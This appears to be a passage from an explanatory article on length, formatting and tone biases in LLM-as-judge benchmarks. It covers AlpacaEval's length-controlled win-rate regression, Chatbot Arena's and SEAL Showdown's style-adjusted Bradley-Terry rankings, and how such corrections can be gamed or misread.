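Besides length, they studied six other cues: the name of the model that supposedly wrote the answer, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, claims of careful revision and the author's social identity. For each one, they followed the same procedure:

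1. Record the judge's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it gives a score.
2. Keep the pairs in which the altered answer's score moved at least two points in the expected direction.
3. Subtract the original answer's activations from the altered answer's.
4. Summarize these differences as a single direction, *v*, with a length of 1.

They then changed the activations directly, a method called steering. While the judge was scoring an original answer, they replaced the activations *h* at one layer with

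*h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength of the change. They left the answer's text alone. If *v* represents the effect of a shortened answer, the judge should score the original as if it were too short.

For Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards the shortened answers shifted the scores by 1.46 points. Shortening the answers themselves shifted the scores by 0.61, and a stronger rewrite shifted them by 0.91. Steering in random directions at the same strength shifted them by only 0.19 on average, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. The judge still gave a valid score in 95.8% of cases, but steering considerably changed how the answers ranked (the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.70).

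The direction probably represents more than length. Because the researchers used only pairs with a large change in score, *v* may partly reflect the general difference between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. A test on four other biases supports this. When the researchers replaced one bias's direction with another's, the scores still moved about 40% as far as with the original, and much further than with a random direction, so some of what each direction captures is common to several biases.

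Steering in the opposite direction can also reduce a bias. For citations, reviewers' opinions and claims of revision, it eliminated 52 to 62% of the difference between the biased and original scores, or 45 to 54% on answers that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. They don't report this test for length. The separate experiment that removed a length direction from reward models suggests steering could reduce length bias too, but it used different models and much longer rewrites.

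These results show that activations can control a judge's response to short answers, but not how that response arose. A judge could develop such a direction in its activations because short answers usually contain less information, because its training data favoured long ones, or because length helped it predict which answers were correct.

### Judges that prefer shorter answers

Some judges favour shorter answers, and each explanation has to account for them. A preference for information can explain why a judge chooses a short answer over a padded one, since padding adds no information and may make the answer less clear. It can't easily explain why Qwen3-VL-4B did worse than guessing on M-JudgeBench when the correct answer had the longer reasoning.

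Judges may ignore an answer's content because they use its length as a substitute for checking it. This explanation doesn't predict whether they will favour long answers or short ones, because a judge could treat length as a sign of either thorough work or confused reasoning.

Training data can explain a preference for either longer or shorter answers. The newer reward models that penalized verbose maths solutions were trained on data selected to discourage verbosity, and Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced a preference for length by training on only 1,000 extra pairs. This explanation is hard to test for a prompted judge such as GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't publish the preference data.

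GPT-4o favoured longer answers when the extra length was often description, but not when it was reasoning. A fixed preference for length learned in training also can't explain this difference on its own. The information added by the extra length may explain it better, since more description can make an answer more useful, but more reasoning steps don't correct a wrong answer.

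## Length-controlled win rates in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses a regression to remove the effect of answer length from its scores, whatever the reason judges favour longer answers. Its default score has been the length-controlled win rate since March 2024, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms (*alpaca_eval*). This rate estimates how often a model would beat the baseline if both models' answers were the same length.

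### How a prompt can change the win rate

Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding one sentence to the tested models' prompts, asking either for as much detail as possible or for the most concise answer that still contained all the necessary information.

GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline, so with its ordinary prompt it scored 50% by definition. It won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to be detailed. With ordinary prompts, Claude 2.1 scored 15.7% and Mixtral scored 18.3%, but telling Claude 2.1 to be detailed raised its score to 24.4%, above Mixtral's ordinary score.

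People use leaderboards to compare models, but a score that changes by 41 points depending on one sentence in the prompt is a poor way to compare them.

Dubois and colleagues wanted the length-corrected score to still behave like a win rate. It had to stay between 0 and 100%, equal 50% when a model was compared with itself, and sum to 100% with the score obtained by swapping the model and the baseline.

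### The regression

The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict. For a tested model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, the predicted probability that *m* wins is

logistic( [θ(*m*) − θ(*b*)] + φ × tanh(*d* / *s*) + [ψ(*m*) − ψ(*b*)] × γ(*x*) ),

where logistic(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)). The length difference *d* is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The regression estimates the Greek letters from the judge's verdicts.

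The model term, θ(*m*) − θ(*b*), is the difference in strength between the two models, as in a Bradley-Terry model. It raises or lowers the tested model's chances equally on every instruction.

The length term, φ × tanh(*d* / *s*), represents how the judge responds to length. If φ is positive, a longer answer has a better chance of winning. Dividing the length difference *d* by *s* expresses it in standard deviations. The formula doesn't subtract the average difference, so zero still means the two answers are equally long.

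The tanh function reduces the effect of each further increase in length, so an answer that is already much longer than the other answer gains almost nothing from being longer still. The function equals 0 when the lengths are equal, 0.76 at a difference of one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and almost 1 at three.

The instruction term accounts for models being better at some tasks than others. For example, the baseline might be much stronger at coding than at anything else. γ(*x*) measures how hard it is to beat the baseline on each instruction, and ψ(*m*) − ψ(*b*) measures how strongly the tested model's results follow that pattern of difficulty. The term explains some of the variation between instructions, which makes the other estimates more precise.

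If a model is compared with itself, the strengths and the instruction coefficients cancel and the lengths are equal, so the sum is zero and the probability is logistic(0), or 50%. If two models swap places, every term changes sign, including the length term, because tanh(−*t*) = −tanh(*t*). The probability then changes from *p* to 1 − *p*, so the two scores still add up to 100%. Any added term that is zero for identical answers and changes sign in a swap would preserve both properties, so the same method could adjust for lists or other features of style.

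To get the length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero, calculates the probability for each instruction and averages the results:

100 × average over *x* of logistic( [θ(*m*) − θ(*b*)] + [ψ(*m*) − ψ(*b*)] × γ(*x*) ).

### Fitting it in stages

The baseline is the same throughout the leaderboard, so its own coefficients can be absorbed into those of the tested models. That leaves three coefficients for each model and one for each instruction. A leaderboard with 128 models and 805 instructions has 1,189 coefficients to estimate from 103,040 verdicts. AlpacaEval estimates them in this order:

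1. Fit one regression to all the models together, with ψ(*m*) − ψ(*b*) fixed at 1, and keep only the instruction difficulties γ(*x*).
2. Fit a separate regression for each model, using those difficulties, to estimate its strength, its length coefficient and its instruction coefficient.
3. Set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities.

The separate regressions keep the leaderboard stable, because if all models shared one regression, each new entry would slightly change every other model's score. The drawback is that the instruction difficulties come from the models available at the first step. Dubois and colleagues accept this because updating the difficulties would mean recalculating the whole leaderboard.

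"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" uses five-fold cross-validation and L2 regularization, which penalizes large coefficients, to avoid overfitting. It also puts a weak penalty on φ to guard against manipulation.

As with Bradley-Terry scores, the fitted coefficients can also predict the win rate between two models that have each been compared only with the baseline, so AlpacaEval can estimate its leaderboard for any other baseline.

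### A worked example

Suppose a model's strength is 0.4 below the baseline's, its length coefficient is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the sum is

−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21,

and logistic(0.21) is about 55%. The raw win rate makes the model look better than the baseline. With the length term set to zero, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is about 40%, so the model now looks worse.

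The same coefficients give different win rates for other lengths.

| Length of the model's answers | Length term | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | −0.61 | 27% |
| Equal | 0 | 40% |
| One standard deviation longer | +0.61 | 55% |
| Two standard deviations longer | +0.77 | 59% |

The length-controlled win rate is 40% in all four cases. A model with short answers gains 13 points from the adjustment, and a model with long answers loses 15 or 19.

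### What the correction does to the verbosity prompts

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranges from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Rise in points | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |
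| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% to 22.0% | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 0.9 | 4.5% to 6.8% | 2.3 |

Dubois and colleagues summarize the effect with the normalized standard deviation across the three prompts, which falls from about 25% to 10%. The documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms gives about 21% and 6%, so the size of the drop depends on the version of the calculation.

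The correction works best for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, length control only narrows the gap between the concise and detailed prompts from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it widens the gap from 5.4 to 6.2. The gap still shrinks relative to these models' scores, because length control raises all of them. GPT-4's raw score is 2.5 times as high with the detailed prompt as with the concise one, but its length-controlled score is only 1.6 times as high.

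A good correction wouldn't necessarily reduce the range to zero, because a concise answer may leave out something useful that a detailed one includes. The table can't show how much of the remaining range comes from such differences in content and how much comes from length bias that the regression didn't remove.

### Two simpler corrections

Other researchers had proposed simpler ways to adjust for length. One is the length-balanced win rate, which splits the instructions into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, then averages the win rates of the two groups.

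Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 700 instructions and wins 60% of them, and writes the shorter answer on 105 and wins 30%. Its raw win rate is 56%, but its length-balanced win rate is 45%, because the 105 shorter answers count for as much as the 700 longer ones. If only ten answers were shorter, those ten would determine half the score, and a few lucky verdicts could change it by many points.

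The length-normalized win rate instead divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. A scaled logistic function worked best of the versions that Dubois and colleagues tried. The normalized score is harder to interpret, since two models' scores against each other don't have to add up to 100%.

The table compares these methods on three measures. Gameability is the normalized spread across the verbosity prompts, and the gain from truncation is the number of points a model can add by cutting off its bad answers.

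| Score | Gain from truncation | Gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Length control does best on correlation and gameability. Length normalization does surprisingly well for such a simple method, and it resists truncation better than length control. The length-balanced win rate is worse than length control on all three measures and is very easy to manipulate.

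### Truncated answers

Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The truncated answers would lose, but the regression can attribute those losses to the judge's bias against short answers and predict that the model would do well if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

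When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty on φ and 12.2% with it. With the penalty, the regression attributes less of the losses to length and more to the model's strength. The researchers report that the penalty has no noticeable effect on the scores of ordinary models.

The penalty reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score. This particular attack would not help anyone climb the leaderboard, because the three versions of GPT-4 listed there had length-controlled win rates between 30% and 38% with their answers intact. The more important concern is that the regression can produce a misleading win rate for any model whose short answers are bad for reasons other than length.

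### Models that always write longer answers

The regression can estimate the effect of length for a model only if that model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this condition, which statisticians call positivity.

If a model's answer is at least three standard deviations longer than the baseline's on every instruction, the tanh is always close to 1 and the length term is practically constant. A strength of −0.4 with a length coefficient φ of 0.8 then gives a raw win rate of 60%, and so does a strength of +0.4 with a φ of zero. Both pairs fit the data equally well, but the length-controlled win rate is 40% with the first and 60% with the second. The penalty on φ should push the estimate towards 60%, which attributes the whole advantage to the model's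 strength rather than to length.

This could explain why one version of Llama 3 8B in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* had a length-controlled score that looked too high compared with its results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers. Its developers had trained it to imitate a stronger model's answers, and it wrote 1,883 more characters per answer than the original. The paper doesn't establish that missing overlap in length was the cause, but it suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers so that the regression has both kinds.

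### How well the ranking matches human votes

The main argument for the correction is that it brings AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Dubois and colleagues found that the Spearman correlation between the two, which measures how similarly they order the models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. They chose a rank correlation because win rates aren't linearly related to Arena's scores.

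With 38 models, a correlation of 0.94 means that a model's positions in the two rankings typically differ by 3.8 places, and a correlation of 0.98 means that they differ by about 2.2 (root-mean-square differences, assuming no ties). The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence favours length control, but 38 models are too few to rule out chance.

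A rank correlation also treats all mistakes of the same size alike. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, argued that Spearman correlation can be misleading because it ignores uncertainty in the rankings and doesn't sufficiently penalize confusion among the best models. After LMSYS accounted for 95% confidence intervals, MT-Bench's agreement with Arena fell from 91.3% to 22.6%. LMSYS was introducing a rival benchmark, but its objection applies to any high correlation that comes mostly from separating strong models from weak ones.

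In April 2024, Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking with Arena's human ranking, which had no adjustment for length and so still rewarded any length its voters liked. They called Arena a "silver standard" because internet users may judge surface features more than accuracy. That August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that controlling for length and markdown changed Arena's ranking.

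The improvement still suggests that the judge's raw scores gave length more weight than voters did. If the judge and voters had rewarded length equally, removing the effect from the judge's scores alone should have made the rankings less similar, but they became more similar. This doesn't show that the right weight is zero, because a partial correction might have matched the votes even better. It also doesn't show that the corrected ranking reflects quality without length bias.

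Data from AlpacaEval's first version show how difficult it is to use human judgments as a standard for length bias. According to figures listed on Ecosyste.ms, a GPT-4 judge chose the longer answer in 68% of pairs with a clear length difference, compared with 64% for human annotators. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time, and a single human annotator agreed with that majority 65.7% of the time. The documentation warns that the crowd workers who annotated the data often favoured style over factual accuracy.

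### How precise the scores are

The standard error that the software reports for each length-controlled win rate can make the score look more precise than it is. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) explains that it measures the error in fitting the regression, not the uncertainty from having only 805 instructions. In the paper's tests, it was at most 0.26 points, while the standard error of the raw win rate was as high as 1.9 points. A different set of 805 instructions could easily change a length-controlled score by more than its reported error suggests, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better.

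### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers comparing preference-training methods kept using AlpacaEval after newer benchmarks appeared. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses the original GPT-4 Turbo judge and reports only the length-controlled win rate, because it correlates with Chatbot Arena. *SP²DPO* (2026) reports both the raw and length-controlled win rates.

Reporting both scores can show when an apparent improvement comes from longer responses. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), the starting model had a raw win rate of 32.9% and a length-controlled win rate of 16.4%. Most training methods raised the raw score, but many lowered the length-controlled one. The best method improved the raw score by about three points and the length-controlled score by less than one.

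Length control can also be a convenient explanation for a disappointing result. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on preferences from GPT-4o scored poorly on AlpacaEval. The paper says the length correction was the likely cause, because this model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on other preferences. But the correction is meant only to remove the advantage of length. If it worked as intended, a longer answer would score the same as a shorter one of equal quality.

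Many researchers have changed the judge or the baseline. *Icon²* (2025) uses an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses GPT-4o. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the baseline because all of its trained models had low win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. Tsai and colleagues replaced both, with GPT-4o as the judge and GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 as the baselines.

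These changes are reasonable within a single study, but they make scores from different studies incomparable. Dubois and colleagues had already found that Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% when it judged itself. The scores of the five models in that test changed with the judge, but their order stayed the same. Tsai and colleagues add that the correlation of 0.98 applies only to the default judge and baseline, so a study that changes them can't cite it as evidence for its own scores.

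### Whether it can still separate strong models

The official AlpacaEval leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software vendor Klu, so it contains no leading models from 2025 or 2026.

The ranking had become implausible even before then. Klu lists the five highest ordinary entries, with length-controlled win rates of 75% to 79%. Three of them build on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. GPT-4o had 57.5% in Klu's July 2024 copy of the leaderboard. Klu warns against treating differences between the two copies as gains, partly because the older one doesn't record every setting. Still, adding new entries shouldn't change an old score, and few people would consider a tuned 9-billion-parameter model much better than GPT-4o in general use.

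Length alone doesn't explain these high scores. One of the Gemma models had a raw win rate of 77.8% and a length-controlled one of 76.7%, so by the regression's estimate, length gave it almost no net advantage. Developers can also train a model towards the judge's other preferences, which length control doesn't correct for. Tsai and colleagues cite an extreme case in which a "null model" reached 86.5% by giving the same specially crafted response to every instruction.

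Tsai and colleagues also trained a small model that overtook a larger one from the same family. Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 45.3% against GPT-4o, compared with 41.4% for the 70B version without that training. GPT-4o rated the training answers, supplied some of them, and judged the final comparison, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. The researchers note that another training method had produced a similar reversal on the public leaderboard, and that such a result doesn't by itself show that a method is better.

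The old baseline also creates a problem for current models, because differences in strength change the win rate less when models are far above the baseline. When a model matches the baseline, an increase of 0.5 in its strength raises its win rate from 50% to 62%. When it is 3 above the baseline, the same increase raises the win rate from 95.3% to 97.1%. With 805 instructions, a 12-point gap is easy to detect, but a 1.8-point gap is about as large as the margin of error. If today's best models beat the baseline, a GPT-4 Turbo version from November 2023, almost every time, AlpacaEval could no longer rank them reliably. The same problem affects models much weaker than the baseline, which is why *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* changed the baseline.

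An old judge may also keep strong models from reaching such high win rates, because it can't always identify the better answer. Lai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which is newer than the default judge, picked the wrong answer in more than a third of JudgeBench's unaltered pairs. The error rate could be lower on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are simpler. But when the judge can't detect the difference in quality between two good answers, its verdict depends on something else, and a newer baseline would not fix that.

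Developers can no longer rely on the default judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives two shutdown dates for it, 26 March and 23 October 2026. A user in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reports that the model became unavailable in March. Researchers can still recalculate length-controlled win rates from stored verdicts and compare new answers with the stored baseline answers, but they need a different judge for any new verdicts.

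The usual replacements, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, will also become unavailable. The software added an option to use GPT-4.1 in August 2025, and several studies have used GPT-4o, but OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and the two remaining GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027. Anyone who switches to a newer judge will have to rerun the older models to compare them with new ones, and check the ranking against human votes again.

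## Style adjustment in leaderboards built on human votes

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tests its length correction by checking whether it brings AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, which is based on people's votes. But Arena's voters also reward length and formatting, so a judge model can agree with them partly because it has the same biases. In August 2024, Arena began to adjust for style with a regression similar to AlpacaEval's.

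Chiang and colleagues classify benchmarks by whether the scores rest on a ground truth or on human preferences, which a model judge only approximates. Arena records people's choices directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Arena's users can ask new questions every day, so the test, unlike a fixed set of prompts, can in principle keep up with what models can do.

Adjusting the votes for style can change which judge looks better. Suppose one judge ignores length and another rewards it as much as Arena's voters do. If they are otherwise equally good, the judge that ignores length will match Arena's style-controlled ranking more closely, and the other will match the ordinary ranking more closely. A correlation with Arena is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which ranking they used.

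### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry regression

In Arena's ordinary ranking, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on their strengths, *a* and *b*. LMSYS added four terms for style:

P(A beats B) = logistic( *a* − *b* + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄ ).

The *z* terms measure how the two answers differ in length (in tokens), headers, bold elements and lists. The γ coefficients measure how strongly each difference is associated with winning votes. The regression estimates these coefficients together with the models' strengths, and the leaderboard ranks the models by strength alone. Arena says it uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because such terms are easy to add.

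LMSYS calculates each difference as a proportion of the pair's total:

*z* = normalize( (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B) ).

Before normalization, comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02, while comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 20 / 60, or about 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but a reader is much more likely to notice it in the second.

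The same formula works less well for formatting. If one answer has no headers, the formula gives 1, the largest possible value, whether the other has one header or ten. If neither answer has a header, the fraction is 0 / 0, and the sensible choice is to treat the difference as zero.

Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each model. The shared coefficient makes Arena less vulnerable to a model that always writes long answers, because votes on other models also help estimate the effect of length. But the adjustment can be wrong for an individual model if voters respond differently to its extra length, for example because it adds examples where other models add repetition.

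### How much the coefficients are worth

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with the three formatting features alone and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length when length is left out. Adding formatting changes the length coefficient much less, from 0.267 to 0.249.

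The practical meaning of 0.249 depends on the word "normalize", which LMSYS doesn't define. The usual method is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, and the comparison of coefficients only makes sense if the features are on a common scale like this. Under that assumption, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, from an equally strong model and with the same formatting, wins with probability

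logistic(0.249) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) = 56%.

If the standard deviation of the length fractions were 0.3, for example, this would describe an answer of 650 tokens against one of 350.

Converting the length effect into Arena points requires the leaderboard's scale. A copy of the older rating code on Hugging Face uses a scale of 400 and a base of 10, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On this scale, the effect is worth 400 × 0.249 / ln 10, or 43 points. Elsewhere, Arena describes the conversion as multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000. If it applied that to coefficients in natural-log odds, the effect would be 100 points. The win rate is 56% on either scale, so it is easier to interpret than the number of points.

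Suppose model A leads model B by 30 points in the ordinary ranking and its answers are consistently one standard deviation longer. If that extra length adds 43 points, A would trail B by about 13 points after the adjustment. An advantage of one standard deviation in all three formatting features together adds only about 13 points, which corresponds to a 52% win rate.

These coefficients describe associations in the votes, so they don't show that voters like padding. In the padding experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people usually preferred the shorter version, but in PRIMEAPE, where the answers were unaltered, they usually preferred the longer one. Both results make sense if readers value what longer answers usually contain. For example, LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized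 trials on the effects of length and formatting.

### How the ranking changed

The adjustment lowered the ranks of several small models and raised those of some larger ones. The table gives the overall ranks of selected models in August 2024. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
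| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS had asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low compared with users' impressions, and adjusting for style provided an answer. Before the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Afterwards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 7 places above GPT-4o-mini and 14 above Grok-2-mini.

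Claude 3 Opus rose further with formatting controlled (to 8th) than with length controlled (to 14th), even though length has the larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends on both the coefficient and how much its answers differ from its opponents' answers, so Claude 3 Opus probably used much less formatting than its opponents. With both controls, it ranked 10th, which fits the smaller formatting coefficients in the full regression.

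LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it ranked sixth overall with and without the full adjustment. Its score may have risen too little for it to overtake another model. In Arena's "hard prompts" category, it rose from fourth to third. The other changes in that category were similar to the overall ones and sometimes larger. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second into a tie for first, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th.

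When many models have nearly equal scores, a model that loses a few points can fall several places. Grok-2-mini's 12-place fall therefore doesn't mean that style accounted for most of its score.

### Emoji and tone

A cheerful answer can appeal to voters without being longer or having more headings. A later Arena post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji count and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. Arena instructed the model to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a calm answer about a disaster should count as neutral.

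Positive tone had a strong positive coefficient even when Arena left out the formatting features, while neutral and negative tones were penalized. With the full set of controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customized that version of Llama for human preference, according to an April 2025 Arena announcement quoted by Willison (2025).

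Arena also compared the tones directly.

| Comparison | Share won by the first tone |
|---|---|
| Very positive against negative | 78% |
| Very positive against neutral | 64% |
| Very negative against negative | 65% |
| Very negative against neutral | 54% |

Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Arena suggests that voters may find them disengaged, especially on creative or open-ended prompts. It attributes the success of very negative answers to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user has asked for an insult. This explanation also fits Feuer and colleagues' result that a model lost nearly all of its score from a model judge when it was sarcastic without being asked.

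Raw win rates exaggerate or understate the effect of tone if models of different strength use different tones. A 64% win rate corresponds to a 100-point lead on the base-10 scale, more than twice the estimated effect of one standard deviation of length. But if the strongest models of the time were also the most cheerful, part of the 64% would come from their better answers. The regression gives a better estimate because it compares tones with the models' strengths held fixed. Its estimate could still be biased if a model writes more cheerfully on the prompts it answers best, and Arena warns that tone and answer quality may be correlated.

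### From an option to the default

In 2024, LMSYS published the style-controlled ranking alongside the ordinary one. Arena's records don't show when style control became the default. LMArena, as the company was then called, still described it as a feature in the post announcing its $100 million seed round. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* begins on 14 July 2025 and has no entry for the switch. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page from April 2026, the changelog has recorded all changes of method since July 2025.

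Arena announced in its changelog on 26 August 2025 that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which implies that style control was already the default for other leaderboards. If the changelog is complete, the switch to that default probably came before mid-July 2025.

Search Arena compares models that look up information on the web, and its leaderboard had opened only three weeks earlier. Arena reverted to the plain ranking model because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it wanted to study the difference first. A search answer might be longer because it cites more sources, and voters might value those sources more than extra text in a chat. An adjustment designed for chat would then remove credit for something users want from a search engine.

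Other changes in 2025 affected every ranking, with or without style control. In July, Arena began giving less weight to frequently compared models so that models with few votes aren't at a disadvantage. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. Arena also limited the number of votes from very common prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes, and excluded conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering. In September, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. These changes could alter a model's rank between 2024 and 2026 even if voters' opinion of its answers stayed the same.

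Researchers can recalculate the rankings with Arena-Rank, an open-source package of LMArena's ranking code. It includes the extended Bradley-Terry model for style control and an example of how to use it. LMArena releases only a fraction of its votes, though, so a recalculated ranking may not match the live one.

Arena's public dataset can lag behind the ranking on its website. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a discussion on Hugging Face, the user andreferretti pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on the website but missing from the dataset. A maintainer then updated the dataset by hand. Anyone who compares a judge with Arena should record the date of the ranking and whether it controls for style.

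### Comparisons in the middle of a conversation

On 12 May 2026, Arena began to count votes from a new source. Since March, it had been turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into comparisons between two randomly selected models. These votes come with earlier messages as context and tend to involve longer and harder prompts. They also had two biases that Arena corrected in its text, vision, search and document rankings:

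- Voters favoured the answer on the left.
- Voters favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier messages.

Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias. The first applies to every comparison that begins in a direct chat and accounts for the left-hand answer's extra chance of winning. The second accounts for the advantage of a model from the same company as the earlier model. As with the style terms, the regression estimates the effects of both features, and the leaderboard leaves those effects out of the models' scores.

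The company advantage could arise because people choose a chatbot whose style they like and then recognize a similar style in another model from the same developer. A model might also continue a conversation more smoothly when a closely related model wrote the first part. The regression would remove the advantage in either case, but only in the second would the answer actually fit the conversation better.

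Arena has also started to rank models on more than votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses records of what people do while a model carries out a task. These actions include downloading a file, expressing disapproval and asking the model to try again. A download may be a better sign of usefulness than a vote, but attractive presentation could still encourage people to download a poor result.

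### SEAL Showdown

Voters on a second leaderboard, a different group, showed a similar preference for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built from comparisons in Scale's chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two anonymous answers to their latest message, one from the model they have been using and one from another. The user picks one, or marks both as good or both as bad.

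In September 2025, the left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If position made no difference, the longer answer won 67% of these comparisons, lost 20% and tied 13%. Excluding ties, it won about 77%.

Adding 2,000 tokens to an answer would not necessarily raise its win rate to 67%. A gap of that size, roughly 1,500 English words, occurs only when one model writes a very long answer, and models that do so may also be stronger. The prompts may also be unusual, since simple factual questions don't need such long answers.

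Scale fitted a Bradley-Terry model with terms for differences in token count, number of markdown elements and loading time. It also included terms for the answer's position and for whether the user had already been talking to the model, similar to those Arena added the following May.

Scale's leaderboard uses the difference in tokens, so it treats 4,000 tokens against 2,000 the same as 2,100 against 100. Arena divides the difference by the combined length of the two answers, which gives 0.33 for the first pair and 0.91 for the second. Arena's version is more plausible for short answers, where a few sentences can double the length. For long answers, it's less clear whether readers respond to the ratio or to the number of extra paragraphs.

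The table shows how each adjustment changed the ranks of seven of the thirteen models.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking mode | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
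| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

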